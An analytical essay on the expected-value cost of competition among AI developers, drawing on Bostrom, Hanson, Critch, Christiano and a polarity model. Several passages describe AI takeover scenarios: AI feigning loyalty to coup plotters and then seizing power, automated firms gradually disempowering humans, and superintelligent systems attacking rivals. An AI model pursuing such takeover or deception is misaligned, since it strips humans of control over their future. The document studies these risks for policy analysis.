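A race may also end in narrow control if one developer gets so far ahead that nobody can restrain it. To prevent this, Forethought suggests that outside overseers could watch how the leader trains and uses its AI. Governments could require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation, which would limit how far ahead it could get. Forethought thinks such measures could make an unbeatable lead very unlikely, although the leading project would still be hugely powerful.

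An analyst has to include this possibility when estimating *V* for the race, without counting the same futures twice. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that one of the five developers wins outright. Its risk of a seizure is then the same as the lone project's, 16 percent. In the other 70 percent of cases, the risk is the 7.3 percent calculated for five projects. The chance of a seizure in a race is

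$0.3 \times 0.16 + 0.7 \times 0.073 \approx 0.10$

or about 10 percent. Adding 0.3 × 16 percent to the full 7.3 percent would give about 12 percent, but would apply both risks to the races that end with one winner. These futures also belong only to the race. The winner may look like a single developer by the end, but the comparison is between two starting arrangements, and it won under the competitive one.

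Narrow control can also overlap with *p*. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and that the AI might later take power for itself. This risk could be high, because a plotter who has replaced human staff with AI has few people left to control the AI. Such a future counts toward *p* rather than narrow control, because humans permanently lose control.

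For example, suppose people seize power in 16 percent of all futures with a single developer, and the AI later takes over in a quarter of those. Then 4 percent of all futures count toward *p*, and the other 12 percent count as narrow control if the people who seized power keep it. If *p* is 10 percent in total, including those 4 points, narrow control makes up 12 of every 90 futures without catastrophe. The share to use when calculating *V* is therefore about 13 percent rather than 16.

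## Estimating what is kept or lost when several powers survive

If a race ends without a catastrophe or an outright winner, several powers will have comparable AI and go on competing, perhaps for a very long time. In the first invented example, this rivalry lowers the future's value by about a ninth, from 90 points to 80. In published arguments, the loss ranges from nearly everything to almost nothing, depending mainly on how long the competition lasts and how much keeping its values puts a competitor at a disadvantage.

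### Selection against what people value

Nick Bostrom sets out the pessimistic case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People enjoy friendship, music and play partly because these activities helped their ancestors survive and have children. If they stop helping, competition among independent powers may eliminate them, even if nobody wants that.

Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. Uploads, which are human minds running as software, might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because it is cheaper. The economy could end up full of highly capable systems that aren't conscious. Alternatively, the winners might stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour and dancing may benefit people now because they show off intelligence or health. If a cheap test could prove the same qualities, people who still danced would be at a competitive disadvantage.

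His remedy is a singleton, because a single authority could tax agents that care only about growth and subsidise those living worthwhile lives. Independent powers would struggle to do this, since any that adopted the tax alone would fall behind.

The loss depends on how long the competition lasts and on how much keeping its values holds a group back. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and the group that keeps its art and leisure grows one percentage point a year more slowly (an invented figure). After 50 years it still holds 38 percent of the total, but after 500 years it holds less than 1 percent. Selection therefore does little harm if the competition ends within a few decades. It also does less harm if defence is much easier than attack, because a slow-growing power can then keep what it has even as its neighbours outgrow it.

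### Hanson's model of a race through space

Bostrom's claim that rivals might burn up the resources of space comes from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson mainly wanted to know whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our region of space and left it looking as empty as it does. His model also applies to humanity's descendants if they spread out and compete.

In the model, space is nearly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later spends its resources on launching more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds but falls behind in the race. Each colony also chooses how far and how fast its seeds fly, and how well to protect them from dust and cosmic rays.

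Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds, and it takes *A* launches on average for one seed to survive the journey. The expected number of survivors is

$G = \frac{N}{A}$

At the frontier every oasis is free, so each survivor founds a colony. If each generation travels distance *x* and takes time *T*, the frontier moves at speed *x*/*T*. Hanson's central result is that the colonists who stay at the frontier are those who maximize *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

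To see why, imagine frontier colonies that each produce two surviving daughters. One of these colonies could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead, and the original colonies would no longer be at the frontier. This continues until no colony can launch any earlier and still replace itself, at which point *G* is exactly 1. If a colony launches a thousand seeds, 999 of them fail, and nearly everything it has grown goes into staying at the frontier.

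Protection becomes extremely valuable in such a race. If the danger per light year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds that must be launched for one to survive to its square root. Where a trillion ordinary seeds would be needed, a million would be enough at half the danger, and a thousand at a quarter of it.

Colonists who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they try to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation. They ignore resources that take too long to exploit. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Much of the loss comes from the colonists' preferences, because plenty of material may be left after the frontier passes, but nobody nearby wants to use it for anything worthwhile.

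The result holds only if colonists' values differ or mutate enough for selection to work on them, and colonies are free to act on those values. The race must last long enough for the fastest strategy to take over the frontier, and it must be impossible to enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, which is plausible only for a very mature civilisation.

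He says that other assumptions would also be reasonable, and suggests that the most serious omission may be slower waves of colonists with different aims, who could use what the first wave left behind. If they started from the same place and travelled at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, they would reach about half the volume of space that it reached in the same time, since 0.79³ ≈ 0.49. At 90 percent of its speed, they would reach 73 percent of that volume.

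The model also leaves out agreements among colonies. Hanson (2008) writes in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' mix of personalities depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they agree on property rights before the first ships leave, the assumption behind the wildfire no longer holds.

### Expanding first and using the resources later

A civilisation that cares about welfare may not have to lose this race. It can copy the fastest colonists, expanding at nearly full speed until it has claimed the most distant region it can reach, and only then start creating good lives. Carrying its values along could slow it down very little, because a colonising probe already needs an enormous store of technical information, and a few extra instructions about what to do at the end add almost nothing to its weight.

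If these instructions slow the probe by one part in a trillion, it will arrive about four days late after traveling ten billion light years at close to the speed of light. Random differences in launch dates and the spacing of stars would affect its arrival time far more.

In an endless universe full of free resources, even this delay would eventually be fatal, because faster colonists would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race covers a finite distance. The incentive to burn resources for speed also falls towards the end, when few oases are left to win. Mutation is a weaker threat than in biology, since computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors.

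This reply counters two of the assumptions behind Hanson's result, that values mutate and that selection has time to work. It does less to reduce the losses from the race itself.

Patient colonists must keep up with the impatient ones while the race lasts, so they burn many of the same resources. They also need the self-control to stop racing at the right moment and defences strong enough to hold what they claim. If those conditions hold, splitting the reachable universe evenly with colonists who care only about speed could be roughly half as good as having all of it, on a scale where value is proportional to resources.

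### Losing influence a little at a time

Competition on Earth might cause damage much sooner. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes a scenario that begins with software for managing companies. The software works so well that firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms start trading mostly with one another and gradually replace their staff, on generous terms, until they form a "production web" that needs no human input.

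Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and cheap goods make it hard to prove that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people agree that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the firms are too well defended for anyone to stop them. They eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to adapt. In the last version, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more remains. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI may therefore not be enough, and Critch thinks society also needs to reduce that pressure.

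*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from the economy to other systems that people depend on. It argues that existing incentives alone could erode human influence, without a sudden leap in AI or any openly hostile system, and that preventing this would take international coordination, regulation and new basic research.

One objection is that an automated firm can be as efficient as its rivals and still serve its shareholders. If its AI does what they want, the firm will not destroy the air they breathe to increase output. In Critch's story, the firms' real goals are opaque products of training, so the story already assumes some failure of alignment. But even with obedient AI, people without shares might have little influence, and each firm might still damage something that everyone shares.

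*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption needs support, because mass unemployment or political revolt could interrupt the investment that further progress depends on. However, a state that feared its rivals might keep investing.

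Critch's ending belongs in *p*, as does any complete and permanent loss of human influence over AI. *V* covers only partial losses, such as a world where people keep control but competition leaves them little room to pursue anything except growth. The cost of competition includes only the part of these losses that rivalry between developers adds, because a single developer could also sell AI to thousands of competing firms, which would face much the same pressure to automate.

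### Copying the winning strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a general reason to expect smaller losses. Whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use a matching strategy to gain a similar amount. The influence has to be flexible, meaning its holders can decide later how to use it.

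The name comes from a proof about certain symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. If the idea also holds for the future, people who start with 60 percent of the world's resources, and have AI as good as anyone's, should end with about 60 percent of the influence.

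Christiano does not claim that this always holds, and lists ways it could fail. A comment, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, groups many of them by cause. Together with points from the discussion, the main exceptions are:

- It may be easier to build AI for goals that are easy to check, such as profit, than for what people really want.
- Institutions have the same problem, and groups may find it easier to coordinate around simple goals.
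- Some values need living people to work out what to do with the resources. Those people need protection, while an AI with a fixed goal can do without them.
- Where humans still matter strategically, values that are easy to argue for have an advantage.
- The world is not a zero-sum game, so someone can gain by threatening to destroy what others value.
- People may care less about the distant future than their competitors do.
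- People may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Some of these disadvantages cause a one-time loss. If people with 60 percent of resources spend half on the present, while AI systems with the other 40 percent save everything, the people's share of long-run influence falls to 30/70, or 43 percent. Others could cause a loss every year. An AI that is slightly better at pursuing profit than at pursuing welfare would give profit-seekers a lasting growth advantage, which brings back Bostrom's problem.

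Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, argues that even a single loss could remove much of the future's value. He also sees a tension between AI that respects its users' wishes and AI that competes well, because users make mistakes that an unaligned rival can exploit. Christiano answers that users can ask for flexible influence and leave the AI to work out how to get it. This works only if people can make AI understand and obey such a broad request, so the assumption depends heavily on solving alignment. The assumption also concerns each power's share rather than the total, so it could hold even if two powers each kept half of a world that their conflict had ruined.

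### Trade and threats

Powers with different values could still get most of what they want. In *Convergence and Compromise*, part of the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that trade could recover much of the value otherwise lost to moral disagreement, but they warn that threats could destroy that value.

For example, suppose there are 100 regions of space, 10 nearby and 90 distant (all figures are invented). Power A wants good lives anywhere and counts every region as 1 point. Power B cares only about the nearby regions and counts each as 10 points. At first each power holds half of the nearby regions and half of the distant ones, so each gets 50 points out of 100 by its own standard. If A then trades its nearby regions for B's distant ones, A gets 90 points and B gets 100.

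Anyone who shares A's values would prefer this to a coin toss over which power rules everything. The coin toss averages 50 points by A's values, since B as sole ruler would create nothing that A cares about. Trade is worth much less if both powers want the same regions for incompatible purposes, or if neither can trust the other to keep a bargain.

Threats can reverse the gain from trade. B might threaten to fill some of its own regions with suffering unless A hands over more. If B carries this out, and one region of suffering is as bad as ten regions of happiness are good, A loses 10 points for each region. Four such regions, or 4 percent of space, would cancel the gain. The ten-to-one weight is at the top of the range MacAskill reports for bads relative to goods. At four to one, canceling the gain would take ten regions.

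B may never need to carry out a threat that works, but A would invite more threats by always giving in. Agreements against extortion would therefore be very valuable. A single accountable government could ban extortion outright and could also divide the regions between people with A's values and people with B's. So the gain from trade counts in favour of several powers only to the extent that a single power would fail to arrange the same compromise.

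### War between the survivors

War can destroy far more than either side hopes to win. The expected loss depends on how often wars occur, how much each one destroys and how long the danger lasts. If wars occur at a rate of *h* a year for *T* years, and each destroys a fraction *L* of the remaining value, the average share kept is

$d = e^{-hTL}$

With an invented 0.1 percent chance of war each year, and half of what remains lost in each war, the survivors keep on average 95 percent of what they started with after a century and 61 percent after a thousand years. After a million years, almost nothing is left. A future with several powers can go well for that long only if they make war much rarer, or less destructive, than in this example.

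Spreading into space may not make the surviving powers safer. In Nautilus, Phil Torres uses ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that humanity's risk of annihilation could rise in a colonised universe. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this Hobbesian picture, in which powers fear one another because no authority stands above them, is "largely flawed and unpersuasive". It accepts that planning for space should take the risk of great suffering into account, but warns that too much scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing there. Distance makes agreements harder to enforce, but it also makes a single war less likely to reach everyone. A war that did kill everyone would count towards *p*, so *d* should cover only wars that leave survivors.

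Another danger comes before anyone has won. If a rival expects the leading project to take everything, it may attack while it still can, by sabotaging data centres, cutting off chips or going to war. Suppose the rival expects an outcome worth 0.5 to itself if nobody wins outright, but only 0.1 if the leader does. An attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping a leader who would otherwise win, and costs the rival 0.1 whether it works or not. If the leader's chance of winning is *q*, the attack pays when

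$0.5 \times q \times (0.5 - 0.1) > 0.1$

which means whenever *q* is above 50 percent. (These numbers are also invented.) The danger is greatest when the leader is close to success. If the leader could guarantee the rival an outcome worth 0.4, the possible gain from an attack would fall to at most 0.05, and it would never pay. That is an argument for sharing power early, but the promise has to be one that the winner can't later break.

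A single developer also risks this loss. To gain a worldwide monopoly that nobody has agreed to, it must pass through the stage when its rivals are most tempted to attack. If there is a 20 percent chance of an attack that destroys 15 percent of the future's value, the expected loss is 3 percent, which an analyst should subtract from the estimated value of having a single developer. A joint project that includes the main rivals would avoid much of this loss.

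### The polarity problem

Whether several powers survive may depend on how quickly the leader can strike. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. They consider AI systems that plan ahead, seek power and improve themselves.

They tentatively think that several surviving systems would be safer for humanity than a single winner. If each system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives people a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They accept that frequent wars among the systems could reverse this judgement, since humans might die as bystanders.

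Their model assumes that the first system will attack all potential rivals as soon as it can. The second starts later and tries to prepare a defence. The first wins outright if

$AT < LT + DT$

where *AT* is the time needed for an attack, *LT* is how far the second system lags behind, and *DT* is the time needed for a defence. The length of takeoff drops out because both systems go through it. In one example, an attack takes about 30 days, the lag is about 15 and a defence takes about three. The defence is ready on day 18, so both systems almost certainly survive. In another, an attack takes six days and the lag is 60, and the first system almost certainly wins.

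Even a small lead could be decisive in the model. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company is two to nine months ahead, so if its AI needed only a few weeks to disable every rival, the speed of the rivals' defences would hardly matter. More developers would tend to shorten this lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will be faster than defences, partly because in cybersecurity an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. But a defender who invests enough may find nearly all the weaknesses.

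The 10 percent argument assumes that the systems' values are independent, which is as questionable here as in the ten-actor example. It also assumes that an aligned tenth can protect people from the rest, but if attacks are easy, that tenth may be among the first defeated.

The model also assumes that an attacker loses nothing by attacking. A real system might hold back if it feared retaliation or could get most of what it wanted by bargaining. The model stops at the first successful attack or defence, but a defence that works today may fail against a later weapon. Somewhat reassuringly, rivals survive in this model only when defence comes quickly enough, so the worlds with several powers tend to be those where defence is easier.

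Most of the bad outcomes here involve humans losing control of AI, so they affect *p*. The condition for a leader to win outright is useful for *V* because it helps estimate how often a race ends with several surviving powers. This condition also applies to human-controlled projects if their leaders are as ready to attack as the systems in the model.

### A multiplier on value after survival

An analyst can combine these effects into a multiplier *m*, which compares futures with several powers to futures with one. It covers only futures without catastrophe or narrow control, because the estimate counts those separately. A value of 1 means that rivalry makes no difference. A simple version is

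$m = (1 - b) \times k \times d \times t$

Here the powers use up a share *b* of resources by competing, and people with good values keep a fraction *k* of their original influence. A share *d* of value survives war, and *t* is the effect of trade minus the harm from threats. If threats do more harm than everything else does good, both *t* and *m* are negative. All the inputs in the table are invented.

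| Type of rivalry | *b* | *k* | *d* | *t* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no trade | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Short, with trade | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.11 |
| Short, with trade and threats | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Long, with trade | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.3 | 0.17 |

The short rivalry loses about 14 percent of the value before trade, so trade has to add about 17 percent to what remains for *m* to reach 1. Trade can add that much if the powers want different things, keep their agreements and prevent extortion, and if a single power would not have made the same compromises. In the long rivalry, trade would have to make the remaining resources nearly eight times as valuable for *m* to reach 1.

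The factors are not independent, although multiplying them treats them as if they were. Powers that use up resources to get ahead of each other are also more likely to fight and less likely to trade, so bad values tend to occur together. A treaty that divided up unclaimed resources could improve all four factors.

The multiplier *m* also has an upper limit, because the value scale stops at 1. If a single power's futures average 0.9, *m* can't exceed about 1.11, which the second row of the table reaches. If they average 0.1, *m* could in principle be as high as 10.

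*m* applies only where several powers survive. If 30 percent of the relevant race futures end with one winner, and those futures are as good as a single developer's, the average multiplier for short rivalry without trade is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.86, or about 0.90.

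## Combining the parts into one estimate

A full estimate needs the probability of catastrophe in each world, the share of the remaining futures that end in narrow control, and a score for each outcome. All the inputs in the worked example are illustrative. On the scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, catastrophe scores 0 and narrow control scores 0.3. A broadly governed future, meaning one with neither catastrophe nor narrow control, scores 0.8.

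With a single developer, the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent, and 40 percent of the futures that avoid it lead to narrow control. In a race, the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent, and 15 percent of the futures that avoid it lead to narrow control. Rivalry also wastes a tenth of the value of a broadly governed future (a multiplier *m* of 0.9), which lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.72.

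### The worked estimate

The average value of the futures without catastrophe is

$V_{\text{single}} = 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.600$

$V_{\text{race}} = 0.15 \times 0.3 + 0.85 \times 0.72 = 0.657$

Multiplying each by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the expected values:

$EV_{\text{single}} = 0.8 \times 0.600 = 0.480$

$EV_{\text{race}} = 0.6 \times 0.657 \approx 0.394$

The cost of competition is the difference in value between the two worlds, 0.086. This is 18 percent of the value of the world with a single developer. That world would lose the same amount of value if its risk of catastrophe rose by about 14 percentage points.

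Adding up the contributions of each outcome gives the same totals. Each cell shows the outcome's share of all futures, its score, and the product of the two.

| Outcome | Single developer | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% × 0 = 0 | 40% × 0 = 0 |
| Narrow control | 32% × 0.3 = 0.096 | 9% × 0.3 = 0.027 |
| Broadly governed future | 48% × 0.8 = 0.384 | 51% × 0.72 = 0.367 |
| **Expected value** | **0.480** | **0.394** |

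A broadly governed future is slightly more likely after a race. The single developer still scores higher, mainly because many of the futures that would end in catastrophe after a race end in narrow control instead, and narrow control has some value on this scale. Someone who thinks narrow control is as bad as extinction would estimate the cost of competition at only 0.017.

The 40 and 15 percent are also higher than the 16 and 10 percent in the earlier seizure example, partly because a small group can gain lasting control lawfully. Using 16 and 10 percent instead would roughly double the cost of competition, to 0.169.

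### Splitting the cost by cause

In this estimate, competition raises the risk of catastrophe but improves the futures that avoid it. An analyst can measure each effect by starting with the single-developer case and changing one input at a time until all the inputs match the race.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe changes first. The chance of survival falls from 80 to 60 percent while surviving futures still average 0.600, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.600 = 0.120. The average then rises to 0.657, but this applies to only 60 percent of futures, so the gain is 0.6 × 0.057 = 0.034.

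In the other order, the average rises first, while 80 percent of futures still survive, so the gain is 0.8 × 0.057 = 0.046. The extra catastrophes then destroy futures worth 0.657, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.657 = 0.131. Apart from rounding, both orders give the same net loss of 0.086.

The order matters because the two inputs multiply each other. Improving futures adds more value when more of them survive, and a catastrophe destroys more value when the future would have been better. The overlap between the two effects is 0.2 × 0.057 = 0.011, and whichever effect is calculated second includes it. Gan's split between the prize and the shared danger depends on the order for the same reason.

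Neither order is more correct, so the usual remedy is to average their results. Competition then loses 0.126 through catastrophe and gains 0.040 through better surviving futures. Averaging gives the same result as splitting the overlap equally between the two causes. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) shows that the two methods agree for any number of causes. Researchers had previously shown this only for up to four.

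The average is called a Shapley value, after a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend it for economic models whose inputs interact. They describe it as the only method with four properties:

- The contributions add up to the total.
- The order of the changes doesn't affect them.
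- An input that never changes the result contributes nothing.
- Contributions scale and add in the same way as the results they explain.

The method can also separate the two effects inside *V*. Three causes can be changed in six orders, which requires calculating the formula for eight combinations of old and new inputs. Averaged over the six orders, the effects are a loss of 0.126 from catastrophe, a gain of 0.081 from less narrow control, and a loss of 0.040 from the waste of rivalry. Waste therefore cancels about half of what competition gains by preventing narrow control. Each extra cause doubles the number of combinations, so ten causes would need 1,024, which is easy for a formula this simple but can be slow for a large simulation.

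These contributions are better reported as amounts than as percentages. Audoly and colleagues caution that percentages can mislead when some contributions are negative. Here, catastrophe would account for 146 percent of the cost, and better outcomes in futures without catastrophe would account for minus 46 percent.

The average is also the wrong figure for judging a policy that changes only one input. If a government facing this race cut the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent and changed nothing else, it would gain 0.131, because the futures it saved would have the race's average value of 0.657.

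### Break-even points

Since nobody knows the inputs precisely, it helps to work out how far each one would have to move to change the answer. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calls the value at which this happens a switching value. In its example, a government project has benefits of £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £958,000. The net value falls to zero if the investment rises by 29 percent, to £2.582 million. Officials who can't predict the exact cost can still judge whether an overrun that large is likely.

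The same method works here. If *n* is the share of narrow control with a single developer, the two worlds are equally good when

$0.8 \times [0.3n + 0.8(1 - n)] = 0.394, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx 0.61$

If *p* is the probability of catastrophe in the race, they are equally good when

$(1 - p) \times 0.657 = 0.480, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.27$

The table gives the break-even point for each main input, with all the others held fixed.

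| Input | Value used | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with a single developer | 20% | 34% |
| Catastrophe in a race | 40% | 27% |
| Narrow control with a single developer | 40% | 61% |
| Narrow control in a race | 15% | none |
| Score of narrow control | 0.3 | −0.07 |
| Score of a broadly governed future after a race | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Even if a race completely prevented narrow control, its expected value under these estimates would be only 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.432. Anyone who defends racing therefore has to dispute one of the other estimates, such as how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe or how likely narrow control is with a single developer.

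Narrow control would also have to be slightly worse than extinction to change the answer. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 1, competition was better whenever narrow control scored below 0.45. The threshold is much lower here mainly because the race adds 20 percentage points of catastrophe risk instead of 10.

In the last row, a broadly governed future must be about 11 percent better after a race than after a single developer. The short rivalry with trade, which had a multiplier of 1.11, would just about meet this requirement, but only under that case's favourable assumptions about trade.

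Break-even points can make an estimate look more reliable than it is, because several inputs may be wrong at once. The cost of competition falls to zero if a single developer leads to narrow control in 50 percent of surviving futures instead of 40 percent, and the race carries a 33 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 40 percent, although neither change would be enough alone.

The break-even condition has a general form that works for any pair of risks. Competition is better when

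$\frac{1 - p_{\text{race}}}{1 - p_{\text{single}}} > \frac{V_{\text{single}}}{V_{\text{race}}}$

With the worked values, the right-hand side is 0.600/0.657, or about 0.91. A race is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least 91 percent of the single developer's. In the worked example it is 75 percent. The earlier conversion of Lifland's estimates gives 56 percent if the single developer is usually careful and 78 percent if it is often careless, so in both cases a race would be worse than a single developer if the surviving futures had these values.

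### If alignment is easy or hard

The 20 and 40 percent risks are averages over very different possibilities. AI may be easy enough to align that even a hurried developer will probably succeed, or so hard that only a patient one has much chance.

Suppose the easy and hard worlds are equally likely. In the easy world, the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent with a single developer and 10 percent in a race. In the hard world, it is 35 and 70 percent. The averages are still 20 and 40 percent.

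| Alignment | Single developer | Race | Cost of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 × 0.600 = 0.570 | 0.90 × 0.657 = 0.591 | −0.021 |
| Hard | 0.65 × 0.600 = 0.390 | 0.30 × 0.657 = 0.197 | 0.193 |
| Average | 0.480 | 0.394 | 0.086 |

Competition doubles the risk in both worlds, but it raises expected value in the easy world and lowers it in the hard one. It raises expected value only if the chance of survival stays above 91 percent of the single developer's. That figure is 95 percent in the easy world and 46 percent in the hard world.

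With these inputs, competition is better on average only if the probability of the hard world is below about 10 percent. Two people who agree on every figure in the table could therefore still disagree about competition if one of them thinks the hard world is very unlikely.

The cost of competition is highest when alignment is moderately hard, because patience can then make the difference between failure and success. On the scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, the main dangers at the easy end are unusually reckless developers, misuse and institutional mistakes. In the middle, developers have to solve increasingly difficult technical problems. At the far end, alignment is probably impossible in practice, so the number of developers matters little unless it affects whether anyone builds the AI at all. If the risk there were 98 percent with a single developer and 99 percent in a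 race, the cost of competition would be only about 0.005.

Averaging the risks before calculating the cost gives the right total here only because surviving futures have the same value in both worlds. But narrow control may be more likely when alignment is easy. Suppose a single developer leads to narrow control in 60 percent of surviving futures in the easy world and 20 percent in the hard one, while a race leads to it in 20 percent in the easy world and 10 percent in the hard one.

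These shares still average 40 and 15 percent across the two worlds. But competition now raises expected value by 0.097 in the easy world and lowers it by 0.252 in the hard one, so the average loss is 0.077 instead of 0.086. The loss changes because more futures survive in the easy world, where narrow control is more common. The easy world accounts for 59 percent of surviving futures with a single developer and 75 percent with a race. An analyst should therefore calculate the expected value in each world separately and then average the results.

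The calculation also gives the value of learning how hard alignment is before choosing. With the original figures, someone who knew the answer would choose a race in the easy world and a single developer in the hard one, for an average of 0.491. Always choosing a single developer gives 0.480, so the knowledge is worth about 0.011. The gain is small because a single developer does only slightly worse than a race in the easy world.

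Learning how hard alignment is would be worth much more to someone who had otherwise settled on a race, because it would raise the expected value from 0.394 to 0.491. In either case, the knowledge is useful only if people get it while they can still change the arrangement. For example, a single developer that learned alignment was easy might refuse to be broken up.

### Checks to run on an estimate

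An estimate with a plausible total can still contain serious mistakes. A reader can find many of them by comparing definitions and redoing a few lines of arithmetic.

Scores from different sources may have different zeros or units. Suppose an analyst finds a score of 0.72 for a future after a race, in a source that defines 1 as a good future under a single power. If that good future is worth 0.8 on the analyst's scale, the correct score is 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576, and the cost of competition is 0.159 instead of 0.086. To combine scores, a reader needs to know what outcome would score 1 in each source, and whether "catastrophe" means extinction or something broader.

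**Double counting.** In the worked example, narrow control makes up 40 percent of the futures that survive with a single developer, but only 32 percent of all futures. An analyst who used 40 percent as a share of all futures would leave only 40 percent for the broadly governed future, and the single developer's value would fall to 0.44. Writing out every outcome as a share of all futures and checking that the shares add up to 100 percent helps, but it won't catch some errors, such as counting a war that kills everyone as both catastrophe and waste from rivalry.

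Most of the race models assign no risk to a developer without rivals. Using zero instead of 20 percent for this risk raises the single developer's value to 0.600 and the cost of competition to 0.206, more than twice the original figure. The opposite mistake is to assume that a lone developer would hurry as much as a racing one, which removes the main advantage of having no rivals. An estimate should include a reason for its risk figure, such as how long the developer would wait and who would check its work.

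An analyst can overstate the case for a single developer by treating a common rule for several developers as if it were one. Suppose a common rule cuts the race's risk of catastrophe to 20 percent and changes nothing else. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.657 = 0.526, compared with 0.480 for the single developer. If the analyst labels the rule "central control" and compares it with the race, the gap is 0.131. Someone could then cite that figure in favour of a monopoly, even though much of the benefit came from keeping several developers.

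*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, gives attempts at a "unipolar" outcome a 75 percent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and attempts at a "multipolar" one 25 percent. These figures can't simply replace the 20 and 40 percent, or be read as strong evidence against a single developer, because the post compares ways of sharing power between nations. Its unipolar stories are about a state that races, often in secret, to dominate the others. In one of its multipolar stories, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single data centre complex, which is a single developer by the definition used here.

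A national project that merged all the American companies would still have foreign rivals, so it might not reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 35 percent and the other single-developer inputs were unchanged, the project's expected value would be 0.65 × 0.600 = 0.390, slightly below the race's.

The worked estimate compares two worlds as if somebody could choose between them. People can only try to create one of them, and a failed attempt may leave things worse than before. The estimate omits both the chance of reaching the preferred world and what would be lost in trying.

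### Counting the chance of success

Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *S* the expected value if it does, and *F* the expected value if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile if

$qS + (1 - q)F > EV_{\text{now}}$

where $EV_{\text{now}}$ is the expected value of making no attempt. Here that is the race's value of 0.394.

Suppose a failed attempt to create a single developer leaves a race worth 0.35, because rival governments have responded by speeding up. (These figures are again illustrative.) Since a successful attempt leads to a world worth 0.480, the attempt needs a 34 percent chance of success. But even a successful attempt may reduce the future's value. In the earlier example of a rival attacking a project before it could win, the expected loss was 3 percent of that value. Including this loss lowers *S* from 0.480 to 0.466 and raises the required chance to 38 percent.

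An attempt at a common rule threatens rivals less, so it might do less damage if it failed. The table uses an assumed value of 0.38 for the race that follows a failed attempt.

| Option | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Chance of success | Value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the race alone | – | – | – | 0.394 |
| Single developer | 0.466 | 0.350 | 50% | 0.408 |
| Common rule | 0.526 | 0.380 | 25% | 0.416 |

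Attempting the common rule is the better option, even though it is only half as likely to succeed. If its chance of success fell below 19 percent, attempting the single developer would be better. Below about 10 percent, leaving the race alone would also be better than attempting the rule. A reader who sees only the values in the second column could therefore choose the wrong option, even if those values are exactly right.

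There is little evidence about *q*. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates that the leading project will attempt a unipolar outcome two thirds of the time and a multipolar one otherwise. Multiplying by the chances of avoiding catastrophe gives 1/6 for a successful unipolar attempt and 1/4 for a successful multipolar one, with catastrophe in the remaining 58 percent of cases. These totals estimate how likely each outcome is. They don't show which attempt is better, because the unipolar total is raised by how often a unipolar attempt is expected.

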